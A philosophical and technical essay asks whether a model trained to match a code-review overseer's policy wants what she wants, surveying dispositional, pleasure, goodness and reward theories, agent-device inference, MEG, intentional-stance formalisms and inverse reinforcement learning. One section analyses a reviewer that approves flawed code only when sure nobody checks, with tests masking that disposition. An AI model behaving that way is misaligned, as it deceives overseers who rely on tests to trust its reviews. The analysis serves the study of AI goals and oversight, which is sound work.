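The overseer fits the stereotype for desiring secure software very well. She rejects leaky code, sees at once what a new attack means for her company, and feels uneasy when a change goes out without review. A model with her policy would behave as she does, down to writing "this one worries me" in the same places. But an identical policy doesn't guarantee that the model has her thoughts and feelings, including the worry it writes about.

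A *narrow* account counts only dispositions to behave, while a *broad* one also counts dispositions to think and feel. On a narrow account, a system's wants depend on its policy and nothing else, so for some function $f$,

$$\text{wants} = f(\pi).$$

If $\pi_{\text{copy}}=\pi_{\text{target}}$, the two systems must want the same things, at least as far as their wants show in the inputs and outputs they share. So the model can't merely want to write what the overseer would write unless that is all *she* wants. On a broad account, $f$ also takes thoughts and feelings as arguments, and these can differ while $\pi$ stays the same.

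Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini instead call an account narrow if it leaves out conscious experience, even if it includes dispositions to think. If silent inferences count, a network that works out whether code is safe and a copy with the same policy that works out what the overseer would write could want different things. Stalnaker's theory is less exposed to this problem than most because, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note, it identifies the relevant inner states by their role in explaining behavior.

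On a broad account, a copy with all of the overseer's behavior and none of her feelings could want secure software in some respects and not in others, and there would be no answer to whether it really wants it. Schwitzgebel makes a similar point about belief. His example is Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to a friend over lunch, but she is afraid and suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described all her dispositions, there is no further fact about whether she *really* believes that her son smokes.

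An AI system can have desires much more easily on a narrow account. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a simulated town in which a language model controlled each resident, using written records of the resident's goals and memories. One resident, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the others, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plan. On a narrow account, wanting to hold a party is roughly being disposed to act in these ways.

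Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are less sure about chatbots in general, because a small change in the wording of a prompt can change what a model does. This makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by many means. They suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own wants, or that one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the variation. A full match avoids this difficulty because the policy covers every wording of every prompt, so the copy is exactly as steady as its target.

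### Dispositions that never show

A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it won't break if someone drops the box. Philosophers call the foam a *mask*, because it stops the disposition from showing without removing it. A *fink* removes the disposition as soon as something triggers it. In David Lewis's example, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass, ready to make it unbreakable the moment anything strikes it. The glass is fragile until then, but no blow will break it.

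Desires and beliefs can also be masked. Schwitzgebel imagines Joe, who knows there is beer in his fridge but won't say so because speaking would set off a bomb. His silence is not evidence that he lacks the belief. Schwitzgebel says such circumstances *excuse* a person from showing a disposition, and he applies the same idea to Hilary Putnam's super-Spartans, who feel pain but hide it.

Now consider a reviewer, human or machine, that would approve flawed code only if it were certain that nobody would check. Suppose that approving a flawed change saves it work worth 1 unit, that being caught would cost it $C$, and that it thinks a check has probability $q$. If it doesn't care about security at all, it approves the change when

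$$1 > qC.$$

To hold back whenever there is any chance of a check, it must be very afraid of being caught. If the smallest chance it takes seriously is 1 in 10,000, then $C$ must be at least 10,000. An honest reviewer also counts the expected harm to users, $S$, which doesn't depend on whether anyone checks, and approves only when

$$1 > qC + S.$$

If $S$ is greater than 1, the honest reviewer never approves flawed code, so the two reviewers behave alike at every value of $q$ except zero.

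The chance of a check masks the first reviewer's disposition to approve flawed code. The disposition is there all along, like the fragility of the packed glass, and thousands of careful reviews do nothing to show that it is absent. A test is a check, so the reviewer will pass any test it knows about. The company could instead tell the reviewer that checking has stopped. But suppose that another program watches for such messages and immediately restores an older, honest version of the model. This program is a fink. The reviewer would then reject the flawed code, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the reviewer had never been disposed to approve it.

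Even at $q=0$, approving the flawed code doesn't prove that the reviewer has no desire for security. The reviewer may want security less than it wants to save work, just as Janet wants a mango less than she wants to stay home. A better test is a case where nobody will check *and* rejecting the change takes no more work than approving it. If the reviewer still approves the flawed code, it is hard to see in what sense it wants the software to be secure.

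A policy covers such cases too, so this reviewer can't have the same policy as an honest overseer. A model that could never become certain that nobody will check, whatever anyone wrote to it, may be an exception. No input would lead it to approve flawed code, so its policy could be identical to the overseer's. Yet if an engineer edited the network to set its estimate of $q$ to zero, it would start approving flawed code. Some philosophers would say that the model is disposed to approve flawed code, but that a permanent part of it masks the disposition. Others think that a permanent part of a thing can't mask its dispositions, and that this model isn't disposed to approve flawed code. On the first view, even a narrow account allows systems with identical policies to want different things, unless it counts only responses to inputs.

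### The man who turns on radios

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he sees nothing good about the radio being on. Many people think he doesn't want it on. If they are right, wanting something takes more than a disposition to act. A model might similarly be disposed to reject insecure code without finding anything appealing about security.

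The belief-sensitive theory doesn't attribute a desire to Quinn's man if he only reaches for the knobs in front of him, because he is then like the woman with the stutter. If he also buys batteries and phones his neighbors to ask about their radios, then on this theory he wants radios to be on. A defender can accept this and add that the man has a strange desire and no good reason to act on it. Quinn used the example to argue that a bare disposition can't make an action reasonable. Whether it also refutes the dispositional account depends on whether a person who wants something must see it as in some way worth having.

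Dennis Stampe raises a different problem with the example of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and whose nervousness about this makes him serve that way. His belief disposes him to double-fault, but he doesn't want to. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau would answer that a desire is a state whose *function* is to produce action, and that making the player double-fault is not the function of his belief. But two systems with the same policy can have states with different functions, because functions usually depend on history. One could even argue that the function of the model's states is to reproduce the overseer's reviews, since training selected the states for doing that.

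Chris Heathwood, whom Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, accepts two kinds of wanting. In the behavioral sense, a person wants whatever he is disposed to try to get, and in a richer sense, he wants only what genuinely attracts him. As one way to apply this to AI, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action when its disposition to act comes from reasoning toward its basic goals, rather than from habit or addiction. On this suggestion, a model that works out the harm a leak would do might be genuinely attracted to rejecting the leak, while a model that had learned the same verdicts by rote would not be, even if their policies were identical.

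### Pleasure, goodness and reward

Other philosophers think that acting is a side effect of desire, not part of its essence. Schroeder's entry sets out the main alternatives, and the table shows how each applies to the code-review model.

| Theory | To want secure software is to... | What the model would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasure | be disposed to enjoy its seeming secure and dislike its seeming insecure | pleasure and displeasure |
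| Goodness | believe that its being secure is good, or have it appear good | a way of representing things as good |
| Attention | keep noticing reasons to make it secure | a process that directs attention to those reasons |
| Reward | use representations of secure software to drive reward-based learning | learning that treats security as a reward |

Galen Strawson supports the pleasure theory with creatures that have feelings about the weather but can't act. If one longs for sun and another for rain, both still do nothing whatever happens, so they have the same policy and opposite wants. A narrow dispositionalist has to deny that they want anything or insist that they would act if they could. Many philosophers object to the pleasure theory that pleasure is what we typically feel when we get what we want, so it can't be the wanting itself. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that a person could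 act from duty and take no pleasure in it. They also argue that if aliens arrived, we could know that they had desires before we knew whether they were conscious.

If the pleasure theory is true and AI systems can't be conscious, it seems that they can't want anything, unless they can have pleasure without consciousness. Schroeder's own theory is that pleasure represents an increase in how far one's desires are satisfied. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think engineers could build something like this into a language agent by having it assess how far each action advanced its goals. But Schroeder's theory explains pleasure in terms of desire, so a pleasure theorist can't use it to explain desire without going in a circle.

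Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, class "no pleasure, so no desires" as one of eight "games of lack", arguments that start from something a language model supposedly lacks and conclude that it also lacks some aspect of a mind. They start instead from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, and argue that it is a complete cognitive agent. Someone who accepts their conclusion can reverse the pleasure argument and reason that if the model has desires, and desires require pleasure, then it feels pleasure. How convincing this is depends on whether one is more confident that the model wants things or that it feels nothing.

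The goodness theory fits the thought that it would be odd to want something that didn't seem good in any way. Rats are a problem for it, since they want to get away from cats but probably don't represent anything as good. Lewis also showed that, within standard decision theory, equating desires with beliefs about goodness leads to inconsistency, because rational people revise the two differently. Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid this result by saying that the desired thing *appears* good, which is different from believing it is good. A copy of the overseer would call secure software good whenever she would, but on their view it shares her desire only if security also appears good to it.

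Schroeder uses neuroscience to defend the reward theory. He argues that a single brain system, which releases dopamine, is the common cause of the actions, feelings and thoughts that go with desire, and that its output is a form of unconscious learning. The theory has the awkward consequence that a creature unable to act or feel could want sunny days. It also gives little reason to think that pure imitation training makes a model want secure software, because the loss compares the model's reviews with the overseer's and never rewards it for secure software. If the overseer became more careful after a break-in, her policy includes that change, and a model that fully matched it would become more careful after the same history. But on Schroeder's theory, the model wants what she wants only if it also learns from reward as she does.

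## Can "the best rationalization of behavior" be stated mathematically?

Two interpretivists can agree that a system wants whatever the best interpretation attributes to it and still disagree about what a particular model wants, because "best" is vague. A formula for "best" would narrow the disagreement. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, treats how to define "goal" and "belief" as an open problem and calls for definitions precise enough to measure which goals and beliefs, if any, an AI system has.

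### Representation theorems

A partial answer has existed since the 1920s. The bets that Ramsey used to separate a person's beliefs from her values led to a family of results called *representation theorems*. Such a theorem starts from a person's preferences among options. If the preferences obey certain axioms, then there are probabilities $p$ and utilities $u$ such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility:

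$$A \succeq B \iff \sum_s p(s)\,u(A(s)) \ \ge\ \sum_s p(s)\,u(B(s)).$$

Here $s$ ranges over the ways the world might be, and $A(s)$ is what happens if she chooses $A$ and the world is in state $s$. The statistician Leonard Savage developed this version. One of his axioms is that if she prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, she prefers $A$ to $C$. Another is that cases in which two options have the same result should not affect her choice between them. For example, if two security scanners do equally well on old code, the overseer should choose between them based on how they do on new code.

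In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) compare Savage's theorem about preferences among acts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's about lotteries and Bolker's about propositions. With lotteries, it is easy to see where the utilities come from. We can give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If the overseer is indifferent between a short delay and a lottery with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst, the delay has a utility of 0.8. Choosing other numbers for the best and worst outcomes would only change the scale, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

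Philosophers dispute whether a person who satisfies the axioms really has the beliefs and desires in the formula. Even if she does, the theorems aren't enough for our purposes, because they take preferences as given and someone interpreting the code-review model has only its behavior. As McGregor and colleagues note, the interpreter can't infer preferences from that behavior without already knowing the model's beliefs. The theorems also allow no mistakes, since a single violation of the axioms means that no $p$ and $u$ fit.

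### Agent or device?

Suppose a mouse in a maze smells cheese at each of ten forks and turns toward it at nine of them. If the mouse turned at random, this exact sequence of turns would have a probability of $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.001. If it wants the cheese but errs 10% of the time, the probability is $0.9^9 \times 0.1$, or about 0.039. Wanting cheese therefore explains the turns better than chance does, because it makes them about 40 times as probable.

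The rule "follow the smell 90% of the time" doesn't mention wants, but it also gives 0.039. It would give the same probability as the first hypothesis for any other sequence of turns, so we couldn't distinguish the two by observing more forks. If one is better, it must be because it is simpler or was more plausible to begin with.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this kind of comparison into a calculation. A *device* description maps the history of inputs and outputs directly to probabilities for the next output. An *agent* description specifies a utility function and an environment, works out the best actions, and assumes that the system takes one of them except for a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. Let $M_d$ be the probability of the observed outputs $y$, given the inputs $x$, averaged over all the device descriptions with more plausible ones counting for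 more. Let $M_g$ be the same average over agent descriptions. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid y,x)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}.$$

The averaging can break the tie. Say that the smell came from the left at five forks and from the right at five, and that every error rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. For a mouse that wants cheese, the average probability of the observed turns is

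$$\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^9\,\varepsilon\; d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{110}\approx 0.009.$$

A device that reacts separately to smells on the left and on the right has two rates, so it could have produced a wider range of behavior and gave less probability to what the mouse did. Its average is $\tfrac16\times\tfrac1{30}=\tfrac1{180}$, or about 0.006, which makes the probability that the mouse is an agent 62%. If the observer considers only devices that treat both sides alike, the two averages are equal and the probability returns to 50%, even though the mouse is the same.

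Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle moving around a grid with four colored balloons. The agent descriptions had one goal for each balloon, and the device descriptions had the triangle react to the square in front of it and its last move. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
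| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The gap in the second row corresponds to odds of more than 900 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. The agent description wins in the fourth row only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that change goals. Without that allowance, the agent description scored 92.1, and the triangle would have counted as a device.

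For a more general version, they suggest weighting a description of $\ell$ bits by $2^{-\ell}$. This captures why we readily treat a Go program as wanting to win. A full description of its neural network is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" is about as short as "keep the temperature near the setting".

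However, "work out what a cheese lover would do, and do that" is itself a device description. It is only a fixed number of bits longer than the corresponding agent description, so no amount of evidence can favor agents over devices by more than a fixed factor. One remedy is to penalize devices for the computing time they use. But agents' planning then goes unpenalized, and nearly everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues propose to compensate by giving utility functions a weight of $2^{-2\ell}$ instead. I would not read much into the exact exponent, because it is a scoring choice and they call the resulting probability subjective.

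The same weighting applies to the two descriptions of the code-review model. "It wants secure software" is probably shorter than "it wants to write what the overseer would write", because the second has to include a description of the overseer. But length depends on the language used, and the second could be shorter in a language with a short name for the overseer and no word for security.

### How well a goal predicts decisions

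Instead of asking whether a system is an agent, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much a given goal helps to predict what it does. Their measure is *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For the mouse, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Draw a causal model. The position of the cheese affects which way the mouse turns, and the two together determine whether it gets the cheese.
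2. Choose a utility function $U$, such as $+1$ for getting the cheese and $-1$ for missing it.
3. For every level of success that a mouse could have, find the most random policy with that level of success. This assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does.
4. Find which of these policies best predicts the mouse's actual turns, and compare it with a coin toss.

For a single decision $d$ in situation $s$, the policies in step 3 have the form

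$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]\big)}{\sum_{d'}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s]\big)},$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. At $\beta=0$ it turns at random, and as $\beta$ grows its errors disappear. With $k$ options to choose from, the score is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\log\tfrac1k\right].$$

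A mouse that turns toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. At 90%, the best $\beta$ is $\ln 3$ and the score is $0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln 0.1+\ln 2$, or about 0.37. Over ten forks, the scores add up to 3.7, and $e^{3.7}$ is about 40, the same factor by which "wants cheese" beat chance above. MEG is the average evidence per decision for the goal over pure chance. It doesn't compare the goal with devices, so the rule "follow the smell" doesn't lower the score.

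MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying all the utilities by the same number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the score unchanged. This includes multiplying by $-1$, so a mouse that avoids cheese 90% of the time gets the same score for goal-directedness toward cheese as one that seeks it 90% of the time. They suggest making the score negative for policies that do worse than chance, which would give the two mice different scores.

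When the goal is unknown, one can search a set of utility functions for the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues did this on a small windy grid with a cliff, using policies that were optimal for reaching a goal region of one to four squares. As the region grew from one square to four, the score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a larger region is easier to reach. The best score their search found stayed between 32 and 36. The policies always headed for the nearest squares in the region, so a narrower goal predicted their behavior better than the goal they were optimal for.

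Another of their theorems covers decisions that can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step. In such cases, the policy is at least as goal-directed toward the intermediate step as toward the outcome. The overseer's reviews affect users only through the code that ends up running, so her policy scores at least as high for controlling which code runs as for keeping users safe, even if she cares about the code only for the users' sake. A high score for a goal therefore can't show that a system wants that goal for its own sake.

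The choice of variables also matters. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly the actions it produces. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would not be very informative. For the code-review model, one would have to look at the effects of its text. MEG also covers only situations that come up. The reviewer that would approve flawed code only when certain that nobody will check gets the same score as an honest reviewer, as long as it is never certain of that.

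### Every environment in which the behavior would be optimal

McGregor and colleagues start from the full policy, so they do cover situations that never come up. To interpret a system, the observer imagines an environment $\varepsilon$ that receives the system's actions and returns inputs to it. At each step, $\varepsilon$ also produces a signal, which the system can't see, for "success" or "nothing". Let $S(\pi,\varepsilon)$ be the probability that a system with policy $\pi$ succeeds at least once. The policy is optimal for $\varepsilon$ if

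$$S(\pi,\varepsilon)\ \ge\ S(\pi',\varepsilon)\quad\text{for every policy } \pi'.$$

The observer may then attribute to the system the belief that its surroundings behave like $\varepsilon$ and the goal of succeeding there. This attribution does not depend on the real surroundings, so the attributed beliefs can be completely false.

Every system has at least one interpretation of this kind. In an environment where success never happens, all policies do equally badly, so all are optimal. An observer can therefore interpret a stone, a random number generator or the overseer as an agent in a hopeless situation.

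This interpretation is trivial because it fits everything. An environment is more informative if the system's policy is the *only* optimal one for it. McGregor and colleagues say that such an environment *specifies* the policy. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that some environment specifies a policy if and only if the policy is deterministic.

To specify a given deterministic policy, they construct an environment that sends random inputs and gives the system a 3/4 chance of success at every step until it departs from the policy. After that, success is impossible. A system that always follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually. One that is sure to depart from it at its third action gets only three chances, so it fails with probability $(1/4)^3$, or 1 in 64. Any other departure also carries some risk of failure.

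Conversely, a policy with randomness in it is a mixture of other policies, and its chance of success is the average of theirs. At least one of them must do as well as the average, so the mixture can't be the only best policy. For example, the overseer rejects a borderline change 70% of the time. Her policy is optimal only if rejecting and approving that change are equally good, and then always rejecting it would be optimal too. By contrast, Orseau and colleagues would count some of her verdicts as errors, as would MacDermott and colleagues.

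A random policy can be the only optimal one for a system with limited abilities. Suppose a driver with no memory has to leave the motorway at the second of many identical exits. If she continues at each exit with probability $p$, she takes the right one with probability $p(1-p)$. This is highest at $p = ½$, so tossing a fair coin at every exit is the only optimal policy for a driver without memory.

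An environment can specify a policy without the policy specifying the environment, so the theorem doesn't show that a deterministic policy reveals what its owner wants. Similarly, $2+2$ equals 4, but we can't tell from 4 alone which sum someone had in mind. A mouse that always turns toward the smell of cheese may want cheese and believe that the cheese is where the smell is. It may want to avoid cheese and believe that the smell always comes from the side without it. Or it may believe that any turn away from the smell would permanently ruin its chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is. Its policy is optimal on all three interpretations.

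McGregor and colleagues doubt that the third interpretation would ever be useful, but nothing in their framework ranks one interpretation above another. They acknowledge that this leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that the limits on what real systems can compute explain this difference, though Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued that simplicity alone can't separate a system's goals from its errors. The framework also can't distinguish beliefs that describe the same fact in different ways, such as the belief that a jar holds seven biscuits and the belief that the square of the number of biscuits in it is 49.

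### Updating beliefs on a success that may not have happened

An interpretation should also make sense over time. If the overseer believed yesterday that a library was safe and has since read about a flaw in it, the beliefs we attribute to her today should reflect what she read. McGregor and colleagues prove that an optimal policy can always be interpreted in this way. The updated beliefs must take account of the system's latest action and input, and must also assume that the system has not yet succeeded, even if it has. They call this way of updating *value-laden filtering*.

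Suppose a radio operator needs to get a warning to a ship at least once but never hears back. If her first call gets through, which happens 90% of the time, the ship switches to channel A. Otherwise it stays on channel B. She should make her second call on channel B, even though the ship is probably on A, because a ship on A already has the warning. An observer who knew what she wanted and saw only the second call might conclude that she believed the ship was on B.

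The observer can also interpret her as 90% confident that the ship is on A but seeing no value in warning it twice. On this interpretation her beliefs follow ordinary Bayesian updating, and McGregor and colleagues show that an interpretation of this kind exists whenever one of the first kind does. Her actions are the same under both, so even when her broad aim is settled, they don't show how much of her behavior to attribute to her beliefs and how much to her values.

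### Missing cheese, finer goals and second mice

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue, mainly against MEG, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a system fits the model an observer has chosen for it.

They first take the cheese out of the maze, so wandering at random is as good a way to look for cheese as any other. MEG is zero because the mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any behavior could get there, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. This is correct, but MacDermott and colleagues can accept it, because they treat MEG as a measure of evidence and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. A hungry mouse in an empty maze still wants cheese. Its policy includes what it would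 do if it smelled some, which an experimenter can test by putting some in.

A mouse might also want cheese and be unable to reach it. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a method from Tom Everitt and colleagues that may help here. It first estimates what a system can do, then compares the system's behavior with the best that a system with those abilities could achieve.

Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not tomorrow. One can always add another condition to a goal and ask whether the system wants that version instead. We can answer some of these questions by experiment, such as by replacing the cheese with bread, but each experiment settles only one of endlessly many conditions. A weight of $2^{-\ell}$ helps by favoring shorter goals. If an extra condition takes 20 bits to state and doesn't improve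 the predictions, it makes the goal about a million times less plausible. MEG has no such penalty, and the narrower goal scored higher on the windy grid.

Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse. The mice watch each other and decide where to go at the same moment, so each decision depends on the other. The causal models behind MEG can't contain such loops. Researchers have developed *multi-agent influence diagrams* for these cases and use them to find an equilibrium, where each mouse does as well as it can given what the other does. But the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions, and it requires assumptions about what the mice know about each other. Code review has the same structure, because attackers try tricks they expect reviewers to miss.

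These objections make it doubtful that any formula will give a unique answer to what the mouse wants. They are less of a problem for comparing a copy with its target. Two systems with the same policy get the same MEG score, and the same set of permissible interpretations under McGregor and colleagues' account, if an observer uses the same causal model, candidate goals and prior for both.

### When the policy is not the only input

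Using the same causal model for both systems is a substantial assumption. Suppose the company runs the copy in a sandbox, where its reviews don't affect which code reaches users. The copy then can't affect users' security, so its MEG score for that goal is zero, while the overseer's may be high. Their policies are identical, so any difference in score comes entirely from where their outputs go.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, bring in the inside of the system as well. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent seeks reward in a world whose state it can't fully see. Biehl and Virgo interpret a machine by giving a map $\psi$ from each of its internal states $m$ to a probability distribution over states of the world, which represents what the machine believes when it is in $m$. The map has to meet two conditions.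 When an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the new belief must be the one that Bayes' rule gives. And the machine's output $\omega(m)$ must be the best action for that belief:

$$\omega(m)=\pi^*(\psi(m)),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for the POMDP. In their worked example, the internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the world is in the first of two possible states. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is above.

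On this definition, two systems with the same policy can have different interpretations. For example, two reviewers might give the same verdict on every change, though only one keeps a running estimate of how careful each programmer is, and that estimate never affects a verdict. An interpretation on which the reviewer slowly comes to trust a programmer can fit only the reviewer that keeps the estimate, because the other has no internal states to represent the growing trust.

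The definition is too strict for most real systems because it requires exact Bayesian updating, which a trained neural network is unlikely to perform. It also allows more than one interpretation of the same machine, since one machine can satisfy the conditions for several different POMDPs.

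## Does a complete record of behavior single out one set of wants?

A mouse that always turns toward the smell of cheese may want cheese or want to avoid it, depending on what it believes about the smell. A similar ambiguity remains even when we know exactly what a system believes, because systems also differ in how well they pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even knowing a system's complete policy isn't enough to separate its wants from its mistakes.

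### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann represent wants by a *reward function* $R$, which gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. A *planner* $p$ is a function that turns a reward function into a policy. It stands for everything that comes between wanting and acting, such as skill, habit and bias. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy $\pi$ if

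$$p(R)=\pi.$$

The observer in their setup already knows the whole policy and how the environment works, so more watching would reveal nothing. They show that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into $\pi$. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns $\pi$ no matter what reward function it receives. This is a "no free lunch" result, one of a family of theorems showing that no method of learning or search does well without assumptions.

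The smallest example is a system that can pick A or B and always picks A. At least three explanations fit.

| Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B | What would serve the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picks the option with the higher reward | 1 | −1 | getting A |
| Picks the option with the lower reward | −1 | 1 | getting B |
| Picks A whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | nothing in particular |

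Suppose a helper wants to give the system whichever option is better for it, and gives it A with probability $q$. If the system values A, the helper's expected loss, compared with giving it the better option, is $2(1-q)$. If the system values B, the loss is $2q$. The larger of these is at least 1, half the worst possible loss, and equals 1 only if the helper chooses by tossing a fair coin. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that generalizes this. Whatever someone does without knowing the reward function, there is a reward function under which their choice is at least half as bad as the worst one available.

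More watching would reveal nothing, so any confidence an observer has that the system values A must come from assumptions about planners.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Most people would say that only the first explanation is believable, because it is the simplest. The standard way to make this precise is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the strange explanations do very well by this measure:

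1. Running a planner on its reward function produces the policy, and the instruction to do so is short. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Given the policy, a few more instructions are enough to write "follow this policy and ignore the reward", paired with a reward of zero everywhere.
3. A few instructions are also enough to write a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, paired with a planner that always takes the most rewarding action available.
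4. So these empty explanations are always among the simplest.

The perverse explanation is barely longer than the sensible one. For any planner and reward function, we can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs again before using them, which leaves the behavior unchanged. So "the overseer wants secure software and is good at getting it" and "the overseer wants break-ins and reliably does the opposite of what would cause them" differ by two minus signs.

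A sensible explanation of a real person is probably much more complex than it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an anchoring experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. An accurate planner has to include the size of this bias and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to specify what counts as a bias, which people disagree about both across and within cultures, and even one person's view changes from day to day. So a sensible explanation seems to contain a lot of information that isn't in the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture, supported by informal arguments.

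The conjecture matters because without it there is a decent reply. The shortest way to write down the policy of a strong Go program may be "make the moves that are best for winning". In that case, "follow this policy and ignore the reward" is short only because it contains the goal of winning at Go, and an observer who found the shortest program could read the goal from it. But this reply doesn't resolve the problem of the minus signs, because the same short program also produces the moves of a player who wants to lose and always chooses the worst moves for losing.

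Length depends on the programming language, but Armstrong and Mindermann answer that operations like reversing a sign are short in any reasonable language. They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation can't supply them. People usually agree about one another's mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

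### What inverse reinforcement learning can recover

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of machine learning methods that infer a reward function from behavior. They avoid the problem by assuming a planner, usually one that acts optimally or one that makes random errors, with worse errors less likely. This can work well in practice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Google Maps estimated travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips, which improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%.

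Even with the planner fixed, many reward functions fit the same policy. Some of the differences are harmless, such as doubling every reward, but others look more like differences in what someone wants. Suppose the overseer in the code-review example gets 1 unit of reward when a secure change goes live and 0 when she rejects it. Now suppose she also gains 3 units when she sends the change to testing and loses them when it leaves testing, whatever she decides. The totals are still 1 and 0, so she acts the same way, but with the altered rewards she seems to love testing and dislike making decisions.

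This kind of alteration is called *potential shaping*. For a step from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, it has the form

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ can give any number to each situation and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. In the example, $\Phi$ is 3 for testing and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is 1. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by potential shaping, by multiplication by a positive number, and by shifts of reward among the possible results of an action that leave its average the same.

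For a planner that balances reward against randomness, there is an exact formula for every reward function that fits. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives it as

$$r_t(s,a)=\log \pi_t(a\mid s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\nu_{t+1}(s')]+\nu_t(s).$$

Here $\nu$ measures how good it is to be in each situation at each time. It can be any function that is zero at the end, and each choice of $\nu$ gives a different reward function.

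The simplest choice is to set $\nu$ to zero everywhere, which leaves $\log \pi(a\mid s)$. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward fits any behavior perfectly. If the overseer rejects a borderline change 70% of the time, rejecting it has a reward of $\ln 0.7$, or −0.36, and approving it has a reward of $\ln 0.3$, or −1.20. The planner turns these numbers back into 70% and 30%. Under this reward function, an action is better the more likely the overseer is to take it. So "wants to write what the overseer would write" always fits the model's policy, but it fits the overseer's equally well.

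Behavior still rules out some reward functions. When a decision has no later effects, every reward function in the set makes rejecting this change 0.85 better than approving it, because $\nu$ cancels. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result that expert behavior fixes the reward only up to a potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to situations and actions that vary continuously.

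Recent work mostly accepts the ambiguity and looks for ways to choose among the reward functions that fit the behavior. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects one with a least-squares rule, while *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* favors rewards with a simple structure, such as those that are zero nearly everywhere. These rules are useful, but they are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because the behavior provides no evidence for them.

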